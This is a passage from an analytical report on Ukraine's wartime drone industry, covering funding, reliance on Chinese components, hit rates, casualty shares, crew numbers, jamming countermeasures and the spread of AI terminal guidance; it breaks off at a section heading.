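The Ukrainian government first helped by making parts cheaper and letting more people buy drones. It launched its Army of Drones programme in July 2022 to build up domestic production. In mid-2023 parliament removed value added tax (VAT) and customs duties from imported drones and components. Cities could also return between 10% and 100% of locally collected income tax to the military units registered there, which spent some of it on drones. The government ended this around the turn of 2024 and moved the revenue to the central budget.

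The Snake Island Institute puts this tax money and the cities' own purchases at hundreds of billions of hryvnias. That can't all have gone to drone makers, whose total revenue in 2023 was just over 44 billion.

Brave1, a government programme founded in 2023, gives grants to defence start-ups and helps them test products with army units. It distributed $2.3 million by the end of 2023, according to the Snake Island Institute, and $40 million in 2024, according to KSE. These grants may have determined which ideas reached the front, but state orders paid for the growth in production. The state's drone contracts for 2024 were worth 114 billion hryvnias (about $2.8 billion), roughly 70 times that year's grants.

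Military units also influence which designs succeed. The DOT-Chain marketplace opened in June 2025 with only about a dozen approved manufacturers, and by February 2026 brigades could choose among some 470 products there. Under another scheme, units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange those points for more drones and other equipment on Brave1's online market. A popular design can therefore get orders from many brigades even if the ministry has not selected it.

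Ukraine's demand for drones is large, but according to Just Security, firms have no guaranteed contracts and can't plan without predictable orders. The state offers long-term contracts to makers that source more than half of their components by value in Ukraine, but ordinary contracts have run for about a year. The state also caps profits at 25% of production costs. *Americans Think These Are Cool Drones, But This Is China's Industry* (Супрун, 2025) reports that state contracts don't allow advance payment, so drone makers can't pay component makers in advance either, and component makers lack the money to keep stock.

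Ukrainian makers of drones and jamming equipment used only 37% of their capacity in 2024 because they lacked government contracts, according to an industry association cited by Georgetown Security Studies Review. At that level, a manufacturer could raise output 2.7-fold without adding capacity, provided it could get the parts. The 2025 budget covered only half of the drones that makers offered. New companies still kept registering, which suggests that factory space and willing entrepreneurs were easier to find than funding.

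### What the dispersed model cost

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, operate more than 250 drone models. Workshops used different parts and assembly methods, so quality and operating procedures varied widely. KSE found that many of the hundreds of new companies lacked basic business skills and knew little about military purchasing.

In December 2024 the government began requiring certificates of compliance with technical standards and expert approval for each model. These rules addressed a real problem, but they delayed deliveries to units that needed replacements immediately. They also created a new opportunity for bribery, because nobody could sell to the army without the right papers. Units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives, according to Just Security.

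Secrecy in drone purchasing made abuse easier. Of the 114 billion hryvnias in drone contracts for 2024, only 15.4 billion, or about 14%, went through public tenders. OSW links the secrecy to several scandals. In August 2025, a Ukrainian court ordered the arrest of a member of parliament in a case over purchases of drones and jamming equipment.

### Russia's large plants and small workshops

Russia relies more on large plants and state companies, with Alabuga building Shahed-type drones in a few big factories. Just Security argues that long-term guaranteed contracts suit Russia's state-owned giants for scaling up a proven design, but that these companies react slowly when new jamming makes a design useless. This may help explain why centralised production has worked better for the Geran-2, which follows a preset route, than it would for FPV drones, whose radios need constant changes.

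Even Russian FPV production appears fairly concentrated. Rustakt, a Moscow drone maker, received over 3.3 million electric motors that Russia imported from a single Shenzhen company in 2024, according to a Ukrainian analysis described in Euromaidan Press' *WSJ* (2025). With four motors per drone, that is enough for about 825,000 FPV drones, more than half of the nearly 1.5 million that Putin's figure for the year implies. Some motors may have served as spares or remained in stock. Still, the imports make Putin's figure, which he gave in a speech, more credible because they appear in trade records.

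Russia also has small workshops, where volunteers assemble FPV drones for particular units much as Ukrainians do. The state has drawn schoolchildren into drone work through competitions sponsored by defence companies, sometimes with extra exam points as a reward. Some pupils build or test drones with military uses (Military Times, 2025). The two countries' industries are therefore more alike than the usual contrast between Ukrainian garages and Russian factories suggests.

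Alabuga also depends on imported parts, although Russia describes its production there as fully localised. *Why Russia's Shahed Drone Program Cannot Survive Without China* (Litnarovych) summarises an investigation by the Ukrainian group Frontelligence Insight, based partly on customs data, which found that Chinese companies supply engines, navigation systems, carbon fibre, electronics and batteries. *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report* (Kohanets) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence examined the wreckage of Russian drones and concluded that 60–65% of the components were Chinese. Although both sources are Ukrainian and have an interest in pressing for sanctions, findings based on wreckage are harder to exaggerate than production targets.

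### What customs data can show

According to Ukrainian customs data, China made 98% of the finished drones weighing up to 7 kilograms that Ukraine imported in 2024, nearly 600,000 aircraft. Its share was about 32% for drones between 7 and 25 kilograms and 9.5% for heavier ones. About 90% of the optical fibre available for fibre-optic drones also came from China.

The defence ministry's statement that 95% of the drones it buys are Ukrainian covers only its own purchases, so it is consistent with the 600,000 imports, which equal more than a quarter of Ukraine's own output that year. According to Buchatskiy, Chinese restrictions prevent the state from buying Mavics on a large scale, so volunteer networks obtain them. Reconnaissance at the front depends on these aircraft, and there aren't enough of them.

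As makers shifted from importing whole drones to assembling them, component imports rose sharply. The Snake Island Institute puts their value at $7.7 million in 2022, $17.6 million in 2023 and $135.5 million in 2024. From 2023 to 2024, the value of component imports rose nearly eightfold, while the value of finished drone imports rose by only 82%.

These values are far too low to cover all foreign parts. $135.5 million spread over the 2.2 million drones that Ukraine made in 2024 is $62 per drone. Just Security puts the price of an FPV drone at $300 to $400, and much of that pays for imported parts. Many motors, batteries and chips presumably enter the country under customs codes that don't mention drones. Reuters also found that Chinese engines for Russian attack drones had been shipped under the false label "cooling units". The customs data are therefore more useful for showing trends than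 for measuring the total trade.

China's direct share of Ukraine's component imports by value fell from nearly 90% at the beginning of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it was 28%, according to Kullab. These figures may overstate the shift away from Chinese parts, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. Poland's drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024, and reached €422 million in the first seven months of 2025.

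Surveys of manufacturers show much less change. When the Snake Island Institute and the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry polled 30 makers, 29 still imported components from China. Only 5% of the Council's member firms said they used no Chinese parts, according to data the Council gave the Kyiv Independent. These figures overstate dependence because a firm that buys a single Chinese chip counts as dependent. Since the customs figures understate it, the true share of Chinese parts by value lies somewhere in between, but no available source measures it well.

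### Chinese export limits

The first restriction came from a company. DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and the price of a Mavic 3 rose from about $2,600 to $2,900 by the middle of that year. The Chinese government followed with wider controls:

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | ban on exporting long-range drones over 7 kg to Russia and Ukraine |
| September 2023 | licences for drone engines, infrared cameras, radio equipment and other items |
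| December 2023 | controls on lidar, which measures distances with laser light |
| September 2024 | limits on flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras |
| October 2025 | new controls on rare earths, which motor magnets need |

The Snake Island Institute describes all of these except the rare-earth controls, which FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025) covers.

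The restrictions slowed makers down, but Ukraine's output continued to rise through every round of controls. Flight controllers became hard to get in early 2024, and some components tripled in price. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Vyriy, estimated that buying through a third country added only 1–2% to the price and said delays were the bigger problem. In the survey of 30 makers, 12 reported delays in deliveries from China.

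Ukraine's drone industry grew while China, its main supplier, allowed the sale of parts, even if reluctantly, so this record doesn't show what would happen if China really tried to cut Ukraine off. Buchatskiy reports that 30–40% of Ukrainian manufacturers don't regard China as a threat, because they believe Chinese suppliers value the business too much. Chinese factories serve both armies and, according to a Financial Times report quoted by ChinaTalk, schedule visits so that Russian and Ukrainian buyers don't meet. In August 2026 Kyiv was still seeking access to Chinese parts and reportedly obtained an exemption from EU rules to buy them, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

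Russia has closer access to Chinese manufacturers than Ukraine does, and its companies have bought entire production lines in China and moved them home. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian maker TAF, was negotiating for the full output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the factory. Another Chinese supplier suddenly had motors available for Vyriy because its large Russian customer had moved a line to Russia and no longer needed to order. Moving an existing line adds capacity faster than designing a factory from scratch, but it is possible only if the owner will sell and the Chinese government doesn't object.

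### Making the parts in Ukraine

Ukraine has replaced many Chinese modules, though progress varies greatly from part to part. The IRON defence cluster, a group of Ukrainian manufacturers, studied the market with the Snake Island Institute in late 2025:

| Part | Share made in Ukraine | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and structural parts | 85% | carbon fibre |
| Communication and control | 50–70% | chips and other electronics |
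| Cameras | 14% | infrared sensors and lenses |
| Motors | 12% | magnets and copper |

The percentages, from Koziuk and Sologoub and from Супрун, measure where a module was assembled. A "Ukrainian" motor may contain Chinese magnets, and a "Ukrainian" battery contains imported cells, so the share of value that comes from Ukraine is lower. The materials are also the hardest part to replace. According to Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, China dominates the supply of permanent magnets, simpler chips and sensors.

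Some firms have switched to Ukrainian parts much faster than the average. Three years ago Vyriy bought nearly 90% of its attack-drone components from China; now it sources 70–80% in Ukraine. In March 2025 it presented 1,000 drones whose main components were all made domestically. The batch showed that a Ukrainian supply chain could work, but it equaled only a little over two hours of the whole industry's output at the 2025 rate.

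Cost is the main reason other firms haven't followed. A Chinese motor costs about $70 and a comparable one from the Ukrainian company Motor-G about $150, according to DroneXL (2026). These prices must be for a set or for larger motors, since four at $70 would use up most of an FPV drone's budget, but either way the Ukrainian product costs about twice as much. Chinese factories have far larger production runs, and Ukrainian tax rules widen the gap. Drone makers import finished components free of VAT and duty, while Ukrainian component makers pay both on their raw materials. This makes Ukrainian parts 10–20% more expensive, a disadvantage parliament could remove by changing the law.

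The supply of thermal cameras is more limited. Ukrainian companies design them but import the sensors and the lenses, which use germanium, a material China has in abundance. Andrii Taganskyi of the camera maker Odd Systems told Kullab that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million. European factories would have to increase production almost sevenfold to meet that need, even if they sold every sensor to Ukraine.

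### A new industry or a redirected one

Ukraine's drone assembly factories, workforce and designs barely existed in 2022. Its engineers have since become good at adapting drones to jamming. The parts, however, mostly came from an existing industry that found new customers. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* finds Chinese materials or components in nearly every drone on either side.

DJI's Mavics are the clearest example of existing production being redirected to the war. Kyiv reportedly bought 60% of DJI's Mavic output in 2023. These drones added greatly to Ukraine's military strength, but the number at the front would have grown rapidly even if DJI had not increased production.

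The Snake Island Institute cites customs data showing that Ukraine imported 530,000 drones in 2022, more than a hundred times its own output. If that figure is right, total supply also grew much more slowly than domestic production. Imports and domestic production together come to about 535,000 drones in 2022 and, with the 600,000 small Chinese drones, about 2.8 million in 2024. On these figures, total supply grew fivefold in two years, doubling every 10 months, while domestic output grew more than 400-fold.

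The 2022 import figure is doubtful, however. It may include toys, because Ukraine gave drones their own customs category only in 2023. Koziuk and Sologoub estimate that volunteers imported only about 9,000 drones in 2022. The true number could be anywhere between these figures, so nobody can say with confidence how fast Ukraine's total drone supply grew in the first year of the war.

Ten million four-rotor drones need 40 million motors, the output of 33 factories like the one Yakovenko tried to buy. China had many such factories because it already made around three-quarters of the world's drones, mostly for civilian customers. If Ukraine had first needed to build 33 motor factories, along with plants for magnets, sensors and battery cells, it could not have reached millions of drones by 2024.

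For robots whose parts are not readily available, such as humanoids, which need gear units, the more useful question is how fast parts factories can grow under wartime pressure. Ukraine's experience with motors suggests that this takes years. Nearly four years into the full-scale war, with urgent demand and government grants, domestic firms supplied about one motor in eight. That share understates what is possible, because Chinese motors were available throughout and most buyers had no reason to pay more for Ukrainian ones. If China had stopped selling, Ukraine would have tried harder and spent more.

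Yakovenko told Kullab that if Ukrainian makers bought only Western parts today, their costs could rise by up to 60% and their output could fall by about as much. A 60% cut to a rate of 10 million drones a year would leave 4 million, about what Ukraine made in 2025. The estimate comes from one executive and assumes that Western suppliers could still get magnets and other materials from China.

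## Losses, hit rates and operators at the front

Armies use up most of these drones the way they use up shells, so a year's output is a poor guide to how many drones exist at any moment. If output is steady and losses keep pace with it, a simple formula gives the average stock:

average stock = daily output × average days between production and loss

At 10 million drones a year, the rate Zelensky gave in July 2026, Ukrainian factories make about 27,400 a day. No source gives an average lifetime, so the lifetimes in this table are assumptions:

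| Assumed lifetime | Average stock |
|---|---|
| 10 days | about 270,000 |
| 30 days | about 820,000 |
| 90 days | about 2.5 million |

The formula slightly overstates the stock when production is growing, because the older drones in the stock date from when output was lower. If output doubles every nine months, the error is about a tenth for a 90-day lifetime and smaller for the other two lifetimes.

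If factories made 10 million civilian robots a year and each lasted ten years, there would eventually be 100 million of them, about 120 times the stock of drones made at the same rate but lasting 30 days each.

Ukraine does not seem to be building up a large reserve of drones. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, puts average use in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month. Ukraine's forces received about 3 million FPV drones that year, or 250,000 a month. Even if every drone had worked, the difference of at most 50,000 a month would have left no more than 600,000 by the end of December, about three months' supply. Molloy's figure for 2024, about 10,000 a month, can't apply to the whole year, because Ukraine made 2.2 million drones that year.

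Ukraine flew roughly 600,000 strike missions in October 2026, if its other units needed as many flights per hit as its Unmanned Systems Forces. Those forces flew 151,500 strike missions that month and hit 64,807 targets, according to Укрінформ's *У жовтні підрозділи Сил безпілотних систем знищили понад 16,7 тисячі російських військових* (2026). Drones from all Ukrainian units together scored 257,264 hits, according to defence ministry figures in Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026).

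Scaling by casualties gives a lower estimate. The branch may have caused 40% of all Russian losses that month, according to Укрінформ's *Сили безпілотних систем за жовтень можуть дати 40% усіх ліквідацій противника* (2026). If drones from all units caused about 70%, the branch caused four-sevenths of the drone casualties, which suggests about 265,000 strike missions across Ukraine's forces. Strike missions could therefore use between a third and almost three-quarters of the roughly 830,000 drones a month implied by an annual rate of 10 million.

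Some drones return and fly again. The branch also flew 104,000 reconnaissance missions in October, which would have taken far fewer than 104,000 aircraft, and heavy bomber drones can make several trips in a night.

### How many drones hit their targets

One of the few detailed records of FPV flights comes from a single team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas. The former Slovak officer kept statistics on the results. Of every 100 flights:

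- 43 hit the intended target and the warhead exploded.
- 31 failed because of Russian jamming.
- About 10 hit the target, but the warhead did not explode.
- About 3 failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on jammers without warning the team.
- At least 3 failed because of radio interference from another drone.

If these categories don't overlap, the remaining 10 or so must include dead batteries, crashes and plain misses.

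The success rate drops to 20–30% if it includes missions the team had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or jamming. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off. So of 100 drones delivered, about 75 could fly and about 32 would hit and explode, or slightly more if the team fixed some of the faulty ones.

Many of the hits also added little, because another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already hit most of the team's targets. Fewer than one mission in ten was a successful precision strike that only an FPV drone could have made.

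Jajcay's record covers one team, and both drones and tactics have changed since. The October figures for the Unmanned Systems Forces also come to 43 hits per 100 strike flights. The exact match is a coincidence, because the branch also flies bombers that can attack several targets on one trip, and its crews are probably better than average. Still, the two records make it unlikely that most piloted drone flights now hit a target.

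OSW quotes three older figures that seem to contradict one another. Accuracy reportedly rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, but in 2024 jamming stopped up to 75% of both armies' drones, and 60–80% of FPV strikes failed to destroy their targets.

The 70% figure comes from an article in *Wired*, and OSW doesn't explain which flights it covers. The figure could be consistent with heavy jamming if it counts only drones that keep their radio link until the final attack. In the worst case, 25 of 100 drones would escape jamming, and 17 or 18 of those would hit.

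The 60–80% failure rate comes from *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a study by the London defence institute RUSI. The figure refers to drones that fail to reach their target, but OSW applies it to strikes that fail to destroy one. The share of drones that destroy something must be lower than the share that arrive, since an armoured vehicle can survive a hit. Jajcay's results are at the more successful end of RUSI's range, with about 53 of 100 flights, or 40 of 100 drones delivered, reaching the target.

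| Figure | Drones counted | Result counted |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (2024) | unclear, perhaps only those still under control | hit |
| up to 75% (2024) | all drones of both armies | stopped by jamming |
| 60–80% (2024) | Ukrainian FPV drones | failed to reach the target |
| 43% (2024–25) | FPV flights by one team | hit and exploded |
| 20–30% (2024–25) | the same flights plus refused missions | hit and exploded |
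| 43 per 100 (October 2026) | strike flights by one branch | target hit |

Long-range drones reach their targets less often. About 10% of Ukraine's do, according to a RUSI study described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russia's do about as badly, since Ukraine intercepted 92% of Shahed-type drones in May 2026, according to Molloy.

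Weather can change the results within a day. The Unmanned Systems Forces hit 437 soldiers on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked in fog, down from 688 the day before, according to *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026).

### What share of casualties drones cause

Most estimates attribute 70–80% of Russian casualties to drones. OSW takes this range from a New York Times report of March 2025, and Molloy puts the share at about 80%. Drones killed or severely wounded 71% of the Russian soldiers lost in September 2026 (32,739 of 46,230), according to official figures in Rushton (2026), *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*.

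The 71% figure divides a count checked against video by an estimated total. For the count, units upload a video of each strike to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1 check it. The total comes from the Ukrainian General Staff, which can't directly count casualties behind Russian lines. The true share is higher than 71% if that total is too high, and lower if some soldiers appear in two videos. Units earn points for verified hits, so they have good reason to film and report every one. Drones also record their own attacks, whereas artillery fire is recorded only if a drone films it.

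It is also hard to attribute a casualty to one weapon. A drone may strike a soldier whom a mortar has already wounded. Molloy reports that drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, so they also contribute to many artillery casualties. Jajcay considers a drone share of 60–70% broadly accurate but points out that it includes all types of drones, so it does not measure how well FPV drones work.

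Drones can cause a high share of casualties despite a low hit rate because Ukraine uses so many of them. By 19 November, Ukrainian drones had hit more than 2 million targets in 2026 and killed or seriously injured over 320,000 soldiers, according to the ministry figures in Averre. If this pace continues and output for the year reaches 10 million, Ukraine will have made four or five drones for each recorded hit and about 28 for each soldier killed or seriously injured.

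Ukraine's defence ministry estimates that killing one Russian soldier costs about $3,000, according to 24 Канал's *Знищити окупанта коштує 3000 доларів* (2026). That sum would buy only six FPV drones at $500 each, so the estimate presumably leaves out most of the drones that failed or flew against other targets.

Recorded hits have risen much faster than casualties. Ukraine logged about 105,800 drone hits in January and 257,264 in October. But drones caused almost 34,000 casualties in March, the most in any month up to late October, and slightly fewer in September. Ukraine wants to reach 60,000 casualties a month, according to Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race*.

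Part of the rise in hits may come from better record-keeping. In September, troops logged more than 1.8 million mission results in Mission Control, the part of DELTA that stores them, compared with about 196,000 a month at the start of the year (Укрінформ's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026)). These records include artillery missions, and a ninefold increase in actual missions is hard to believe. More likely, many units had only just begun to use the system.

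The targets have also changed. Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, according to a Ukrainian military spokesperson quoted by Rushton, and many Ukrainian drones now attack other drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) that Ukraine's forces neutralised more than 43,000 tactical Russian drones that month. If Ukrainian drones brought down all of them, these interceptions made up about a sixth of the month's drone hits.

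The rise is clearer for the Unmanned Systems Forces, which hit 13,468 soldiers in September, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). But Vernon reports in *Fighting for Survival*, a July 2026 commentary on the war, that Ukraine has moved most of its drone pilots into this branch, so some of the increase may reflect transfers from other branches.

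### The people behind each flight

An FPV drone needs at least a pilot and a navigator. Cheap models have no compass or satellite navigation, so the navigator follows the flight on video and gives the pilot directions. A reconnaissance crew usually has to find the target first and keep it in view. Other people repair drones, prepare them for launch and bring new ones to the front. One soldier told Molloy that intercepting another drone takes both a flight crew and a radar crew.

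No available source gives the total number of people in these crews. OSW counted more than 60 drone formations, ranging from small units to regiments. We can work out a rough headcount from the higher flight estimate of 600,000 strike missions a month, or about 20,000 a day. If a crew of four flies ten missions a day, about 2,000 crews, or 8,000 people, would be on duty at any time. The total might be two or three times as high after allowing for rest, training and casualties. That is roughly as many people as it takes to assemble 10 million drones a year, and it excludes reconnaissance crews.

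Pilots take much longer to train than drones take to build. The standard Ukrainian course lasts about five weeks, and Jajcay writes that reaching a high level can take months. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job instead. Experienced pilots still missed targets or flew into trees and power lines.

In 2025, drones were probably scarcer than pilots. A typical brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500, according to OSW, while factories had spare capacity. One FPV pilot told Matlack and colleagues that a single unit needed hundreds a week.

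By 2026 the shortage may have shifted to skilled crews. Vernon estimates that results vary almost tenfold between the best and worst combinations of unit and drone. The points system favours successful units because they achieve more with the same number of drones. A shortage of good pilots would also fit the flat casualty figures, but Russian adaptation could explain them equally well.

Pilots are also hard to replace because the enemy targets them. Molloy calls the drone operator the most valuable asset on the battlefield and the first target. Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to a RUSI report summarised by Forces News. Crews place their antennas away from the pilot because radio signals can reveal a position.

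Long-distance remote control could ease the problem. Fedorov announced in April 2026 that Ukraine was expanding a system that lets interceptor pilots work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad. A pilot in Lviv is much safer and can help wherever an attack happens, but someone near the launch site still has to prepare the drones.

Drones can reduce the number of soldiers needed to hold the front, despite all this labour. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that used to require dozens of soldiers in trenches.

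### Countermeasures and obsolescence

Drone designs lose effectiveness as the enemy adapts. In 2023, FPV drones relied mainly on two radio bands, so they were relatively easy to jam. Over the next two years, makers moved to a much wider range of frequencies, and jamming the whole range took far more equipment than either army had. Matlack and colleagues found that a problem, its solution and the enemy's response often follow one another within weeks. Molloy reports that major modifications to long-range drones take four to six weeks.

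Fibre-optic drones show that an effective answer to jamming can exist for years before it is widely used. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it built its first one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. OSW reports that Ukraine's forces had some in 2023 but dropped them in favour of AI guidance. Russia began using them at the front in 2024, and their mass use from early 2025 helped drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine then had to catch up. Cheap fibre and heavy jamming mattered more to the spread of these drones than the invention itself.

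A volunteer reconnaissance pilot told Matlack and colleagues that outdated drones still worked in quieter sectors, where Russian resistance was weaker. In the most contested sectors, an army has to keep replacing its equipment to maintain the same results.

Interceptors have become another cause of drone losses. Ukrainian drone units brought down more than 320,000 Russian drones between January and late September 2026, about 220,000 of them fixed-wing, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026). Russia must replace the reconnaissance drones it loses this way just to maintain its view of the front. But the 43,000 tactical drones neutralised in October equal only about 7% of the monthly output that Ukraine attributes to Russia's FPV programme, so most Russian FPV drones must end in an attack, a crash or a lost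 signal.

Because of countermeasures, growth in output can exaggerate growth in military effect:

multiplier for hits = multiplier for output × (new hit rate / old hit rate)

If drone output doubled while the hit rate fell from a hypothetical 40% to 30%, hits would rise only 1.5-fold. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, said in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. He gave no figures, and the results for October 2026 suggest that the hit rate has not collapsed.

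Obsolescence also makes it hard to turn a production boom into a lasting fleet. An army could store a million FPV drones after a ceasefire, but a year later many might need new radios to fly against an enemy that had kept improving its jammers.

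## How far autonomous functions have spread

Jamming made armies want drones that could do part of the pilot's work. An FPV drone's radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and nears the jammers around its target. Jamming and other radio interference ended about 37% of the flights in Jajcay's record. If onboard software can fly the last stretch, losing the link matters much less.

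By the end of 2026 both armies were using several autonomous functions, which had spread very unevenly:

| Function | What the software does | What people still decide | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | flies the last few hundred metres to a marked target | the target and the moment of attack | mass production; share of all drones unknown |
| Navigation without satellites | finds the drone's position from camera images and stored maps | the route and destination | regular use on larger drones |
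| Finding and recognising targets | marks likely vehicles, soldiers or aircraft in video | whether to attack what it has marked | mass use on the ground, growing use on board |
| Choosing and striking without approval | selects a target and attacks it | the search area and types of target, before launch | combat trials and limited use |
| Launch and landing | takes off, hovers or returns | when and where to launch | limited use; full automation in development |
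| Coordination of many drones | passes control between pilots or times a joint attack | targets and roles, in most systems | limited use; true swarms experimental |

The evidence for these ratings is uneven too. Developers publish results for products they want to sell, units report on small numbers of flights, and outside analysts rely heavily on interviews with both.

### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance takes over only after a person has flown the drone to the area and found a target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a demonstration. The pilot saw a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, which put a red square around it. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another steered the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. If jamming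 then cuts the link to the pilot, the drone keeps flying towards the marked target.

The Ukrainian company behind the demonstration, The Fourth Law, sells the system as a module, TFL-1, which consists of a small computer with a camera. The module costs $50 to $100 and takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises reporting by Le Monde. A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched the company test a drone with this module in a field outside Kyiv. An employee drove an old car along a dirt road, and once the software had locked onto it, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew to the car by itself. The test shows that the function works, but a single car on an open road is a much easier target than a camouflaged vehicle behind jammers.

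The technology went from trials to mass production within about a year. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of that year's output. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) concluded that neither army was using such drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

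Three months later, The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy began mass-producing an FPV drone with TFL-1 as standard. The drone cost $448, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones—and They’re Already Winning*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, predicted at the time that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months, or by about June 2026. In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* still described putting AI on every front-line drone as a goal.

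### Does guidance raise the hit rate to 70–80%?

The best-known claim about terminal guidance is that it raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS based these figures on agreement among several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, and did not measure them itself. Some of the companies it interviewed sell guidance systems. CSIS does not report the number of flights, the targets or the jamming conditions behind the figures.

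The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. CSIS describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. The multiplier is 3.5 to 4 only with the higher starting rate of 20%.

The improvement from guidance looks largest when compared with poor pilots. Front-line operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A 70–80% success rate with guidance would be 1.4 to 2.7 times higher than the rate for those skilled pilots.

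The Fourth Law's own figures imply a higher success rate for drones without its module than CSIS gives. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on Ukrainian defence technology, reports that the company's drone has a hit rate of about 80% in combat and that the module increases mission success two- to fourfold. Together, these figures imply a success rate of 20–40% without the module. The American company Shield AI gives a rate of 75% or more for munitions that use its software, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026), but that figure also comes from the company's own data and covers different weapons.

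The 70–80% figure may also count only drones whose software had locked onto a target, which would exclude drones that crashed, lost their link or found no target on the way.

Jajcay's record allows a rough estimate of how much guidance could increase the number of explosions per launch. Of 100 flights, 53 reached the target and 43 of those ended in an explosion. Another 37 flights ended because of jamming or interference. If software had saved all of them, 90 flights would have reached the target and about 73 warheads would have exploded, at the same dud rate. If software had saved only half, because the others lost their link before the pilot could mark a target, about 58 would have exploded. A competent crew would therefore get about 1.3 to 1.7 times as many explosions. This estimate ignores ordinary misses, some of which better steering might also prevent.

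The few published unit results are consistent with that range. All ten launches hit their targets in the first trial that Velhan describes. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade, which bought 100 modules, reported that roughly half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. Because both samples are tiny, the first result is statistically compatible with any true success rate above about 69%, and the second with a rate from about 27% to 73%.

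Guidance also works better against some targets than others. CSIS notes that current systems can reliably hit something as large as a tank, but not its weakest point. An engineer in Velhan's article says soldiers on foot are especially hard to recognize with confidence without advanced optics. Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, so a success rate measured on vehicles in 2024 would overstate how well the same module works against infantry in 2026.

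The October 2026 results of the Unmanned Systems Forces, 43 hits per 100 strike flights, provide another check:

average hit rate = guided share × guided hit rate + unguided share × unguided hit rate

If guided drones hit 75% of the time and the others 30%, guided drones made about 29% of the flights. If the others hit only 15% of the time, the guided share was about 47%. So either fewer than half of the flights used guidance, or guidance works less well than its makers claim. The calculation is crude because the branch also flies bombers and fibre-optic drones.

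### What a hit costs with and without the module

The module can be worth buying even if the published hit rates are far too high. Dividing 100 by the hit rate in percent gives the number of drones needed per hit, and multiplying that number by the price gives the cost. This table assumes a $400 drone and a $50 module:

| Comparison | Hit rate without and with | Drones per hit without and with | Cost per hit without and with |
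|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, low end | 10% and 70% | 10 and 1.4 | $4,000 and $640 |
| CSIS, high end | 20% and 80% | 5 and 1.25 | $2,000 and $560 |
| Jajcay's team and CSIS's midpoint | 43% and 75% | 2.3 and 1.3 | $930 and $600 |
| Jajcay's team and the Nemesis brigade | 43% and about 50% | 2.3 and 2 | $930 and $900 |

The module adds 12.5% to the drone's price, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than an eighth, for example from 43% to 48.4%. A $100 module would need to raise it to about 54%. These calculations leave out the costs of crews, warheads and transport, which would strengthen the case for the module because fewer flights would be needed.

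Fitting 10 million drones a year with such modules would cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The Ukrainian government signed drone contracts worth about $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, so the modules would cost roughly 3–7% of annual spending at that pace. Reliability and the supply of parts are therefore more likely than money to have held back adoption.

The module also reduces training time. An instructor told CSIS that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in hours or minutes, compared with about five weeks for the standard pilot course. But soldiers still have to fly the drone to the target area and find the target, so a few hours of training can't replace the whole course.

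### The cable as a rival answer

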